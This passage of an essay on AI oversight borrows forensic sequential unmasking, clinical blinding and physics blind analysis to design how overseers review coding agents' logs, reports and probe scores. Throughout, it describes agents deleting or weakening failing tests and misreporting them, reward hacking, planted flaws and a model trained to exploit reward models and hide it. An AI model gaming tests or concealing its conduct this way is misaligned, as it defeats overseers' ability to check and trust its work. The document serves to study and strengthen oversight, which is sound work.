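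Even if the argument is right, it supports inspecting internals at some stage, not necessarily first. Lindsey's team also inspects them when investigating incidents, often to learn what a model was "thinking" when it acted. In those investigations, the researchers already know about the misbehaviour and examine the internals to explain it.

Text is still central to monitoring. According to Taylor and colleagues, language models are commonly used to review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. Many companies have no alternative, because they use closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. *Rogue AI agents* points out that such a company can see the outputs, tool calls and logs but generally not the activations, so it has to trust the developer to monitor those.

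A company that runs an open-weight model can build its own probes. The essay's author and colleagues trained probes on two open-weight models to assess an agent's next tool call. The probes predicted the call's risk level with 90.3% accuracy on one model and 88.5% on the other, and whether the call was needed with 75.3% and 71.4% accuracy. The essay acknowledges that such probes may partly be detecting evidence already visible in the text. If so, an overseer of a closed model loses less by having to start with the log.

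## Order of information in forensic science

AI companies choose the order of their checks mainly to save money and time. Forensic laboratories control the order in which examiners see evidence because one piece can change how an examiner interprets the next. The best-known example is a fingerprint that the FBI matched to the wrong man in 2004.

### The Mayfield case

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Investigators found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and the FBI searched its database for a match. The search software lists the most similar prints, and an examiner compares them with the one from the crime scene. The examiner matched the print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and two colleagues and a court-appointed examiner agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody. The FBI withdrew the match after Spanish police traced the print to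 an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

The US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General investigated the error and published its findings in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). The error was partly bad luck, because as many as 10 points in the crime-scene print corresponded to points in Mayfield's, which is extraordinarily rare. Searching the prints of millions of people makes such a coincidence more likely, because the search picks out the most similar prints whether or not they belong to the culprit.

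But the examiners had also reasoned in a circle, letting details in Mayfield's clear print lead them to see details in the murky crime-scene print that weren't there. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*, recount that the first examiner reinterpreted five of the seven points originally marked on the crime-scene print to fit Mayfield's better.

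Mayfield was Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. The Inspector General found that the examiners knew neither fact when they made the match, although CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a guide from a US forensic research centre, suggests that these facts biased it. The examiners learned both facts later, which probably made them less willing to reconsider after Spanish police reported in April that the prints didn't match. Hiding Mayfield's background might therefore have helped the FBI correct the error sooner, but it wouldn't have prevented it. Mayfield's fingerprint misled the examiners at first, and they had to see it to do their job.

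The FBI responded by requiring examiners to finish and document their analysis of the crime-scene print before looking at any known person's print, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). When examiners compare two prints, they generally start with the poorer-quality one so that the clearer one doesn't influence how they read it.

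The FBI told the Inspector General that it had issued no report with a known fingerprint error since 2004. That record can't be attributed to the new order alone, because the laboratory also expanded its teaching of the examination method from about four hours to six weeks and, in the riskiest cases, added a second examiner who doesn't know the first one's conclusion. The record also includes only errors that someone has discovered.

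### What examiners change after seeing the second print

Ulery and colleagues, some of whom worked at the FBI, measured how much fingerprint examiners revise their first reading of a print. They gave 170 practising examiners 22 pairs of prints each. For each pair, software first showed only the crime-scene print, and the examiner marked its minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. The software then showed a known person's print alongside and recorded every change the examiner made to the original marks.

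The table gives the share of comparisons in which the examiner added or deleted at least one minutia.

| Examiner's conclusion | Prints from the same finger | Prints from different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 90.3% | One case only |
| Inconclusive | 55.8% | 23.3% |
| No match | 40.8% | 28.1% |

Examiners changed their marks more often when the prints came from the same finger, even when they wrongly concluded that the prints came from different fingers. This suggests that the second print often drew their attention to real features they had overlooked. A panel of examiners reviewed a sample of the changes and considered most of them reasonable, but found a few features that nobody could have detected without seeing the other print.

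The one false match looked like a repeat of the Mayfield error. The examiner had marked 17 minutiae on the crime-scene print. After seeing the second print, they deleted 16, moved the remaining one and added 13, then rated the comparison "easy". Ten other examiners saw the same pair, and none declared a match.

Such changes in a single case are a poor warning sign. A laboratory that rechecked every match for which an examiner had added or deleted a minutia would have to recheck about 1,530 correct matches in this study to find one error, and even extensive changes sometimes accompanied correct matches. The examiner's habits over many cases were more informative. This examiner deleted an average of 7.5 minutiae per comparison, the most of anyone, while the median was 0.7. A company could likewise look for overseers who regularly abandon their first reading when they see a flag, although one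 careless examiner is weak evidence for the method.

Everyone in the experiment marked the crime-scene print first, so the results don't show that this order prevents false matches. They do suggest that keeping detailed records can affect judgement. Examiners had judged some prints good enough to rule a person out but not to identify anyone. When the second print came from the same finger, they still declared a match for 26% of these, compared with 1.8% in an earlier study that didn't require examiners to mark features. The matches were correct, but having to annotate a log in detail may similarly make an overseer more willing to reach a verdict.

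### From sequential unmasking to LSU-E

DNA analysts face a similar problem when a sample is degraded or contains DNA from several people. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed that a case manager should know the whole case and release information to the analyst in stages:

1. The analyst examines the crime-scene sample alone. They record which genetic variants it contains, how many people contributed to it and how likely it is that the test missed something. They also write down which variants would include or exclude a person as a contributor.
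2. The case manager reveals the DNA profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim, and the analyst updates the record.
3. The analyst calculates how common people who fit the remaining DNA are in the population.
4. Only then does the analyst see the suspect's profile.

The procedure requires the analyst to set the standard for a match before seeing the suspect's profile. An overseer could similarly list the tests that the log must contain before reading the agent's account of which tests it ran.

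The procedure was proposed before there was much evidence for it. In a published reply, the biologist Jeffrey Wells objected that nobody knew how often this bias affected DNA analysis, so nobody would be able to tell whether the procedure had helped. Another critic, Brent Ostrum, reviewed eight studies of bias in forensic work and found that four had tested only students. Two others had tested qualified fingerprint examiners, but only five in one study and six in the other. In both, misleading context mostly pushed examiners towards declaring that prints didn't match, which is the opposite of what happened to Mayfield. Krane and colleagues agreed that more research was necessary but thought it foolish to assume in the meantime that DNA analysts were immune to such a common bias.

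*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) developed the idea into Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU). Examiners still begin with the crime-scene evidence, but they also state how confident they are in their conclusions, and LSU limits what they may change after seeing the suspect's material. For example, a laboratory might let them revise a feature they had marked as doubtful but not one they had marked as certain.

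LSU works only where there are two things to compare. In 2021 Dror and Kukucka published an expanded form, LSU-E, for any expert judgement. A pathologist, for instance, would examine the body before reading about the case. The method has five main steps:

1. Remove information that has no bearing on the task.
2. Examine the evidence itself and record a judgement.
3. Rank the remaining information by objectivity, relevance and biasing power.
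4. Reveal it in that order and record a judgement at each stage.
5. Document every change and keep the earlier versions.

Information is objective if different experts would interpret it the same way, and relevant if the task requires it. Its biasing power is how strongly it pushes a person towards a particular conclusion. The most objective, most relevant and least biasing information should come first. For example, Dror says a detective should watch camera recordings before reading eyewitness testimony.

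Someone has to identify the evidence before using these criteria to rank information, because the criteria don't determine which item is the evidence. For example, an examiner must start with a smudged crime-scene print, even though it is less objective than the suspect's clean one because examiners will disagree more about what it contains. Identifying the evidence is easy for a fingerprint but much harder for an AI model.

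### The casework worksheet

Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned LSU-E into a worksheet. The user enters a piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each of the three criteria, and describes how to limit any harm it might do to the decision. A worksheet for the coding agent might look like this, with ratings invented for illustration and 5 as the highest:

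| Information | Biasing power | Objectivity | Relevance | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test log from the company's server | 2 | 5 | 5 | Read it first, with the code |
| Agent's report | 4 | 2 | 4 | Read it after recording a view of the log and code |
| Probe score | 4 | 3 | 3 | Reveal it after a provisional verdict |
| Reputation of the agent's maker | 3 | 2 | 1 | Withhold it |

The probe score is the hardest to rate for objectivity, because the criterion concerns interpretation. Everyone who sees 0.88 reads the same number, but overseers may disagree about what it implies for this report.

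CSAFE recommends completing the worksheet before the information reaches the analyst, but considers it effective at any point in the work. It seems less useful later, because an analyst who then rates a suspect's criminal record as highly biasing has already read it, and the worksheet can only make the analyst more aware of the risk. AI companies have an advantage here because they can use software as the case manager, which avoids the risk of a human case manager accidentally revealing withheld information in conversation.

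### A direct test of sequencing

*Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) tested whether sequencing reduces bias in predictions of reoffending. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people, most with no experience making such predictions, watched a short training video. They then read about a fictitious man sentenced to four years for rape and used a standard scoring tool to estimate his risk of reoffending.

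The tool needs only facts such as the man's age at release and his criminal history. The correct score put him at below-average risk, with a 12% chance of another violent offence within five years. Some participants also read details that made him seem more dangerous but that the tool doesn't use, such as his lack of empathy for the victim. After scoring the case, everyone learned the correct score and said whether their own assessment would be higher, lower or the same.

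| Group | When participants read the irrelevant details | Scored the case correctly | Departed from the tool's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully blind | Never | 81% | 48% |
| Sequenced | After scoring | 77% | 72% |
| All information first | Before scoring | 68% | 76% |

Nearly all the departures were upwards. Withholding the details made a clear difference, but delaying them made almost none. The results were about 21 times more likely if the details caused bias than if they didn't, and about 7 times more likely if delaying the details had no benefit than if it had one. The second ratio fell below 3 when the researchers excluded people who had scored the case incorrectly, so the evidence that delaying the details has no benefit is weaker than the evidence that they cause bias.

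Even in the blind group, almost half departed from the tool's result. They may have been influenced by their own beliefs about sex offenders, whose risk of reoffending people tend to overestimate. Neither blinding nor sequencing can remove a bias that a person already has. An overseer who believes that AI agents always cheat, or never do, will read the log with that belief regardless of the order of the evidence.

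### The dispute over the test

Kukucka, who helped develop LSU-E, and Quigley-McBride, who led the work on the worksheet, argued in a commentary that the experiment gave too pessimistic a picture. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) answered three of their objections in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*.

Kukucka and Quigley-McBride pointed out that LSU-E excludes irrelevant information altogether, whereas the experiment only delayed it. Oberlader and Verschuere replied that forensic psychologists often can't exclude it. They have little guidance about what is relevant, and German law requires them to assess each case individually. The experiment tests what is likely to happen where nobody can filter the file, but it isn't a fair test of LSU-E as its designers intended it.

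The commentary also criticised the feedback on the correct score, which real experts don't receive. The researchers had included it so that everyone would start from the same number. The feedback may have hidden a benefit of sequencing, because it removed any advantage that a group had gained by scoring the case more accurately. The blind and sequenced groups had read the same material when they scored the case, so their results can be combined. Together, 79% of them scored it correctly, compared with 68% of those who had already read the irrelevant details. This gap could be due to chance, and the comparison wasn't planned, but the gap is what LSU-E would predict.

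The last objection was that the experiment couldn't show how people's assessments changed as they learned more. Oberlader and Verschuere accepted this and suggested asking people to think aloud in future studies. Participants in the sequenced group had only filled in the tool before reading the irrelevant details. They hadn't given an overall assessment of their own, so they had no earlier opinion to defend or revise. The radiologists who read animal X-rays in the study by Fogliato and colleagues did record a diagnosis first, and they rarely changed it after seeing the AI's. We can therefore learn little from the forensic experiment about overseers who must write "accept" or "reject" before they see a flag.

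A second preregistered experiment also found that sequencing gave no protection against bias. In *Blind to the Truth?*, 467 participants scored an alleged victim's statement on four set criteria and then judged its overall credibility. They received background information before scoring, after scoring or not at all. The background didn't affect the scores, but it strongly biased the final judgement, whether participants received it before or after scoring.

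MacLean and Schael found a similar split in a study of workplace investigations. Professional investigators and students had to separate facts from opinions in a witness statement, either before or after judging it. Those who did this before judging the statement mistook fewer opinions for facts, but the timing didn't affect how credible they found the witness or what they thought had caused the event.

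Together, the experiments suggest that a good order can protect a narrow, structured task more easily than an overall verdict. This makes sense because people give their verdict after seeing everything, whatever the order. The coding agent's overseer can benefit more from a set order if the early task has consequences of its own. For instance, a company could reject any code whose final version has no test run in the log, whatever the overseer thinks after reading the report.

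Most participants in the risk experiment were laypeople, and experts may resist irrelevant context better. *Professionals experienced with Statement Validity Assessment focus on statement characteristics* (2026) found that 325 German professionals relied more on the content of a witness's statement than on information about a possible motive to lie. But expertise may not be enough, since the FBI's examiners were also experts.

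### Where managing context has helped

The clearest benefits come from withholding information completely, as in the experiment on reoffending. The facial recognition study described earlier also shows how withholding context could help a laboratory. The researchers assigned criminal records at random, yet participants more often picked out an innocent person as the perpetrator if they had read that the person had committed similar crimes.

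An independent second opinion also seems to work well. The Inspector General describes a large FBI study in which fingerprint examiners judged the same pairs of prints without knowing each other's answers. A second examination would have caught every false match and most of the missed matches. In ordinary FBI checks, the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion. The study didn't compare the two kinds of check, so we can't tell from it how much of the benefit came from blinding and how much from having another person look.

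Standard procedures also reduce bias, but they don't remove it. Oberlader and Verschuere cite a 2013 study by Murrie and colleagues in which trained practitioners gave an offender a higher risk rating if they believed they were working for the prosecution rather than the defence. The difference was smaller with a highly standardised tool than with one that left more to their judgement.

If a company has enough staff, this evidence favours using two overseers rather than giving one a carefully ordered file. One overseer could judge the log and the code without ever learning about the flag, while the other investigates the flag. A single overseer eventually has to see all three and will find it harder to judge the log and the code separately from the flag.

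### Two readings of the analogy

Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E) is a procedure in which experts start with the evidence and see other people's conclusions later. An overseer following it would start with a model's output or its internals, depending on which of them is the evidence.

If the output is the evidence and a probe score is a conclusion about it, the overseer should read the output first. This order suits questions about the output itself, such as whether an agent's code is safe to run. But it assumes that the output, like a fingerprint, wasn't produced to persuade the examiner. That is roughly true of the code, which will run the same way however well the agent describes it, but not of the agent's report, which was written for the overseer.

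If a model's activations are like a forensic trace and its output is like the suspect's account, the overseer should inspect the internals first. This analogy suits questions about why the model acted, such as whether it deleted a test to hide a failure or because the test was out of date. It assumes that the activations accurately record the model's reasons and that the overseer can examine them. But the overseer sees only a probe's score, so starting with the internals is like reading a colleague's conclusion before examining the fingerprint.

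A probe's score should count as a measurement only if the probe has proved accurate on very similar cases. Sarfati's probe for file overwrites nearly meets this standard. A deception probe applied to an unfamiliar kind of task does not, so the overseer should examine the evidence before seeing its score.

On either reading, the report is a kind of testimony and should come after the code and the log, so the two readings differ only on when to show the probe score.

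The second reading applies best to the researchers who interpret internals. A description from a natural language autoencoder is often ambiguous, like the crime-scene print in Madrid. A researcher who already knows that the agent deleted a test may find a guilty motive in a vague phrase, just as the FBI's examiners found Mayfield's ridges in an unclear print. The FBI's practice of starting with the poorer print suggests that this researcher should write down an interpretation of the description before reading the output.

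Another precaution is the evidence line-up, which *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes as asking examiners to pick the correct match from a set that includes decoys. Researchers could mix descriptions from the suspicious run with descriptions from harmless ones, then ask a colleague who doesn't know which is which to tell them apart. If the colleague can't, the researchers probably read the guilty motive into the descriptions.

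The researcher should therefore interpret the model's internals before reading its output, and the overseer should examine the code and the log before learning the researcher's conclusion. A company can arrange both by having the researcher finish early and using software to withhold the conclusion until the overseer has finished that examination.

The order matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as Krane and colleagues stress in their reply to Wells. If the log clearly shows that the agent deleted a failing test, the overseer will probably reach the same verdict in any order. If the agent replaced a strict test with a looser one and called it a simplification, the overseer has to judge whether the change was reasonable, and a high probe score or a reassuring report could sway that judgement in either direction.

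## Blinding in medicine and physics

People who run clinical trials also have to judge ambiguous evidence, such as when deciding whether a wound has healed, and many of them hope for a particular answer. They can often hide which treatment a patient received from the person who judges the result. Physicists who measure a quantity have no treatment to hide, so some of them hide the result from themselves until they have settled how to calculate it.

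### Patients, carers and assessors

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the new treatment and which get a comparison, such as a placebo. Anyone who knows which treatment a patient got can bias the result. Patients may report less pain because they expect the new treatment to work. Carers may give more attention to the patients who receive it. Outcome assessors, who judge how patients are doing, may see improvement that isn't there. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, studied the three groups separately because the usual label, "double-blind", doesn't specify who was blind.

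The outcome assessor corresponds to the overseer, and is often the only person a trial can blind. In a psychotherapy trial, for instance, patients and therapists know who is having the therapy, but the person who rates the patients' depression afterwards needn't know. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found that 44 of 52 trials reported blinding their assessors, including all 18 that relied on ratings by an assessor or clinician, although five of those 18 didn't explain how they kept the assessors blind.

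### Two assessors for the same patients

The most direct way to measure an assessor's bias is to have a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) analysed 21 trials (4,391 patients) that did this for a yes-or-no outcome. Most of the outcomes, such as whether a fracture had healed, required judgement.

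To see how the bias was measured, suppose a trial has 100 treated patients and 100 controls. The blinded assessor finds unhealed wounds in 40 treated patients and 50 controls. The odds of an unhealed wound are 40/60 with the treatment and 50/50 without it, so the odds ratio is 0.67. The unblinded assessor agrees about the controls but counts ten more treated patients as healed, which gives an odds ratio of (30/70)/(50/50) = 0.43. Dividing the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one gives 0.64. Without bias, this ratio would average 1.

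On average, unblinded assessors in the 21 trials exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% (ratio of odds ratios 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). They counted 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors among the controls and 35% fewer among patients who had received the new treatment. In every trial, the blinded and unblinded assessments differed in at least one other way that might have contributed, such as one assessor examining patients while the other looked at photographs.

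In a typical trial, reclassifying 3% of patients would have removed the bias, and the two assessors agreed on 78% of patients. A company that checks only how often its overseers agree could therefore miss a serious bias, so it should also check the direction of their disagreements. If overseers who have read the agent's report often accept work that others reject, and the reverse rarely happens, the report is probably making them too lenient.

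The bias doesn't always favour the new treatment. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014) found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of new treatments by about 27% in seven trials. But in four trials that compared oral and intravenous forms of the same drug, they seemed to favour the older, intravenous form, although chance could explain that result. If assessors favour the treatment they expect to work better, the direction of an overseer's bias may likewise depend on whether the overseer expects agents to cheat.

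### Why a larger study found no average bias

MetaBLIND, a 2020 study by Moustgaard and colleagues, appears to contradict these results. It compared blinded with unblinded trials within each of 142 meta-analyses (which pool trials on the same question), covering 1,153 trials in total. For blinding assessors of subjective outcomes, the average ratio was 1.01 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18). The study found no clear effect of blinding patients or carers either.

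One possible explanation is that subjective outcomes leave more room for bias than objective ones, such as death. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, found a ratio of 1.01 in studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes, compared with 0.64 for subjective yes-or-no outcomes alone. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found a ratio of 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

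But subjectivity can't fully explain the disagreement, because MetaBLIND's figure for assessors already excludes objective outcomes. Among the remaining outcomes, the bias didn't grow with subjectivity. Page and colleagues take their 0.64 from Hróbjartsson's 21 trials, so it differs from their 1.01 in the method of comparison as well as the kind of outcome.

The method probably matters more. MetaBLIND compared different trials, which may differ in many ways besides blinding. For example, Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that trials run under everyday conditions may use blinding less often and also find smaller benefits, partly because they do less to ensure that patients follow the treatment. This could hide exaggeration by unblinded assessors. Comparing a blinded and an unblinded assessor within the same trial avoids this problem, but few trials do this, and researchers may be more likely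 to do it where they already expect bias.

The two findings' intervals also overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so an average exaggeration of around 10% would be compatible with both.

Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled comparisons within 83 trials and found a ratio of 0.86. Comparisons between trials gave 0.82 before adjusting for other differences and 1.04 after. The adjusted figure comes from the same 397 trials as MetaBLIND's result for assessors, so it isn't independent support. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found no effect of blinding assessors, even for subjective outcomes. Trials with unblinded patients or carers did report different rates of harm.

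The comparisons within trials are more relevant to AI oversight because they come closest to changing only what the judge knows. Most of their outcomes required judgement, so they apply best to ambiguous cases, such as the loosened test.

### Hiding the signal region

A physicist makes many choices when analyzing data, including which events to discard and when to stop looking for errors. If they can see the result as they work, they may keep searching for errors only until it looks right. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* defines a blind analysis as a measurement made without looking at the answer.

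One technique suits searches for rare events. Physicists looking for a rare decay of a particle called a kaon knew that real cases would fall within a small box on a plot of mass against momentum. They hid everything in the box until they had used the events outside it to estimate how many ordinary events would fall inside, and had fixed their selection rules.

Suppose the box contains three events, one of them near the edge. Physicists could find equally respectable reasons to widen the rules and keep that event or to exclude it, depending on whether they hope for a discovery or doubt one. Hiding the box prevents this, because they don't know which events a rule will affect.

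According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), an analysis is fully blind only if researchers accept the result once they see the hidden data, without changing any step of the analysis. This is risky if the hidden data contain a fault that nobody anticipated. To reduce the risk, researchers can examine a small part of the data first, use it to adjust the method, and leave it out of the final result.

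Chekanov (2021), in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, argues that physicists use blinding inconsistently in searches for new physics, and that published articles often don't explain how strict the blinding was.

### Adding a secret offset

The hidden box method, which conceals part of the data, doesn't work for measuring a quantity that depends on all the data. Physicists can instead add a secret number to the result and subtract it at the end.

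The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, a US laboratory, measured how fast the spins of muons rotate in a magnetic field. Muons are particles similar to electrons but heavier. An earlier measurement had differed from theory by 2.4 parts per million (ppm), a possible sign of unknown particles. The analysts knew both the earlier value and the theoretical prediction, and either could influence their choices.

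The Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment hid its answer in two ways, one of which was to time the detectors with a clock running at a secret rate. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* that the rate was between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz instead of 40 MHz. Only two people, both outside the collaboration, knew the exact rate (*Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment*, 2022). Independent Fermilab scientists checked the locked clock every week (*Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment*, 2020).

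Each analysis group also had its own software offset. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) describes how a group entered a phrase, which a program converted into a hidden shift of up to about 24 ppm in either direction. The same phrase always gave the same shift, so the group could rerun its analysis and see how a change in method affected the result.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, let x be how far the measured frequency lies above a reference value, in ppm. Without blinding, Team A's analysis would give x = 1.0 and Team B's would give 1.4. The slow clock adds 48 to both. The software adds 9 to Team A's result and subtracts 14 from Team B's.

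| Stage | Team A sees | Team B sees |
|---|---|---|
| Separate software offsets of +9 and −14 | 58.0 | 35.4 |
| Common software offset of +5 | 54.0 | 54.4 |
| Software offset and clock shift removed | 1.0 | 1.4 |

At first, neither team can adjust its work to match the other's or the theory. Once each has finished its analysis and had it reviewed, they switch to a common offset that nobody knows. They can now see that they disagree by 0.4 ppm and look for the reason, but they can't tell which is closer to the theory. They remove the remaining offsets only after deciding to publish.

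In the real experiment, five teams worked this way, and the final result was precise to 127 parts per billion. The range of possible clock shifts was about 400 times wider than that, so analysts couldn't have guessed the answer closely enough to steer towards it. But the experiment had no unblinded team for comparison, so it can't show how much bias the offsets prevented.

Researchers have to choose carefully what to hide. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) describes an experiment in Japan in which researchers measured two frequencies and needed the difference between them. They gave each frequency a separate secret offset, because a shared one would have cancelled out in the subtraction and revealed the difference. They also barred the person who wrote the blinding program and the person who held the password from doing the analysis.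 In a demonstration in May 2023, they revealed an offset of −1,926 Hz.

### Planting fake signals

Hidden boxes and offsets keep a known answer from influencing the method, but they don't show whether the method would find something real. Researchers can test that by planting a signal in the data.

In 2010 the LIGO observatories in the US and Virgo in Italy had not yet detected gravitational waves, which are ripples in space. Analysts knew that a small team might secretly plant a fake signal at any time. The team did this by moving the detectors' mirrors to imitate the effect of two dense objects merging, as *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) explains. Analysts named the event the "Big Dog" because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major.

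The search detected the planted signal. *Gravitational Waves* (2012) recounts that nearly everyone soon believed the signal was either real or planted. The collaboration then spent a great deal of time and effort analysing it and writing up the results before an "opening of the envelope" revealed that it was fake. Some details of the signal had puzzled the analysts, partly because the team that planted it had used slightly outdated software. A fake with such faults can test whether people notice a signal, but the faults may also reveal that it is fake.

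An earlier test had exposed a gap in the procedure. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that one fake signal arrived during ground vibrations near a detector. A rule for discarding poor data removed that period, so the signal never reached the final list of events. The organisers revealed the fake signals before the analysts had checked the discarded data, so nobody learned whether the analysts would have found this one unprompted.

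Anyone who plants fake signals also needs to keep complete records of them. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) reanalysed old LIGO data and found what looked like two neutron stars merging in June 2007. Their software estimated that noise would produce a signal that strong less than once in a billion years. They had already excluded every fake signal in the public and internal records they checked, but this one was missing from those records. They identified it as a fake only because another data channel showed that someone had moved the mirror.

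### Setting the standard before opening the report

The physicists who used hidden boxes and offsets could study their data in detail, but they had to choose their method before they knew what result it would give. A company could ask the same of its overseers without permanently withholding any evidence from them.

Before seeing the coding agent's output or its probe score, the overseer could write down what acceptable work requires. The log must show a test run on the submitted version of the code, all 212 tests must have passed, and a person must have approved the removal of any test. The overseer would then have to apply these requirements equally to a polished report and a clumsy one. Without them, an overseer who reads a convincing explanation for a missing test may decide that its absence is acceptable.

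The company should set the probe's threshold in advance too. If it lowers the threshold from 0.70 to 0.65 to catch a bad report that scored 0.66, it can't count that report as evidence that the probe works.

Secret offsets could help engineers who evaluate probes. An engineer who hopes for a hit rate of 90% may stop looking for mistakes once the screen shows 91%. A colleague could add a secret number to the displayed rate and remove it only after the engineer has finished checking the calculation. Researchers comparing two orders of inspection could work with groups labeled only A and B, and learn which was which after finalizing their analysis.

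Overseers shouldn't have to follow their criteria as rigidly as physicists do after unblinding their data. If the code meets every requirement but contains an obvious danger that nobody foresaw, overseers must be able to reject it. One reasonable rule would let an overseer reject work for a new reason, as long as they record the reason, but require a second person's agreement to accept work that fails the original criteria. That would make overseers less likely to lower the standard because of a persuasive report.

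### Planting bad reports

Since real bad reports are rare, a company can measure its overseers faster by mixing in reports that it knows are bad. If overseers catch 40 of 50, their hit rate is about 80%. The margin of error is roughly

2 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.11,

so the true figure for such reports probably lies between 69% and 91%.

Planting too many bad reports at once would distort the result. Suppose 20 of 1,000 real reports are bad. Adding 50 planted ones raises the share of bad reports from 2% to nearly 7%, and overseers who notice may become more suspicious than usual. Spreading the 50 over 10,000 real reports raises the share only to about 2.5%.

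LIGO fakes signals by moving its mirrors, and the company could make its fakes in a similar way. If the company writes a false report itself, it can test its overseers and any software that reads text, but not the probe, because no agent produced activations while writing the report. To test the whole system, the company has to get an agent working in an isolated copy of the software to delete a test and misreport it. Even then, as with Anthropic's sleeper agents, planted misbehaviour may produce different activations from the unprompted kind. Researchers have planted flaws in whole models to test auditors, which raises the same difficulty.

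The company must also make sure that accepting a planted report never releases the bad code. It is just as important to keep a permanent record of every fake. Otherwise, engineers might later mistake a planted report for a real one and use it to fit a probe or to estimate how often real agents lie. A forgotten fake signal at LIGO was nearly accepted as a real astronomical discovery.

### Where the comparison fails

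An AI agent can adapt to its overseers, whereas a muon's spin rotates at the same rate whatever analysts decide to measure. If developers reward agents for passing a fixed list of checks, training may encourage reward hacking. For example, an agent might run all 212 tests on the final code after making one of them so weak that it can't fail. A company should therefore fix its criteria before each review, revise them between reviews, and hide some of them from the agent.

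Physicists also have more time than overseers. The Muon g−2 collaboration could keep its answer hidden until every team had finished its analysis. The coding agent's overseer has twenty minutes, and software may have to stop a dangerous command within seconds. With so little time, overseers can only use criteria that someone prepared earlier for that kind of task.

In clinical trials, assessors can do their whole job without learning which treatment a patient received. But the coding agent's overseer must eventually read the agent's report, so the company can only delay it, as in forensic sequencing, until the overseer has set the criteria and checked the code and the log against them.

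## Audits in which the auditors do not know the flaw

A planted report tests whether an overseer notices one piece of bad work. A company can also plant a flaw in a whole model and ask auditors, who may be people or AI agents, to find it by investigating how the model behaves in general. In a blind audit, the team that plants the flaw doesn't tell the auditors what it is. Because the team knows the answer, it can check which tools lead auditors to the flaw and whether inspecting internals helps more than reading outputs.

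### What the organisers can hide

Suppose the company trains a copy of its coding agent to delete failing tests whenever a user mentions a deadline. It then asks several red teams (groups that probe a system for weaknesses) to examine the copy. The organisers can hide four facts from the teams.

| What the auditors don't know | Mistake this helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| What the flaw is | Looking only for that flaw, and seeing it in ambiguous evidence |
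| Whether there is a flaw | Reporting something because the exercise seems to demand it |
| Which model they are examining | Relying on the developer's reputation or on earlier audits |
| What other teams have found | Repeating another team's error |

If the auditors knew that the agent deletes tests when it has a deadline, they would give it a task with a deadline and find the deleted test within minutes. That would show only that they can confirm a flaw they already know about, whereas in a real audit they have to think of it first.

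If auditors aren't told whether a model has a flaw, the company can include sound models and measure false alarms. If auditors given five flawed models and five sound ones report a serious flaw in all five flawed models and three of the sound ones, their hit rate is 100% and their false alarm rate is 60%. A test with only flawed models would not have revealed the false alarms.

Neutral names can hide which model is which, though auditors may recognise a model by its style. Other teams' findings are useful, so the organisers may only need to delay them. If three teams each have a 40% chance of finding the flaw, and their chances are independent, at least one of them finds it with probability

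1 − 0.6³ = 0.78.

If the second and third teams just follow the first team's lead, the probability stays near 0.40. The teams can pool their results once each has written down its own.

An AI auditor may already know about a model's flaw from its training data if the flaw has been published. For one exercise, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the paper that had introduced the flawed model. Similarly, a human team can't repeat an audit once it has learned the flaw.

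### Anthropic's 2025 exercise

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four human teams to investigate it. The teams didn't know the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it.

The objective was to please reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, by exploiting their errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the exercise, describe how the researchers planted it. They first trained the model on text that included documents about an invented academic paper attributed to the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but one was a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act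 on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

An auditor who noticed chocolate in an omelette recipe had found only one of dozens of odd habits. To succeed, the auditor had to find the single motive behind them all.

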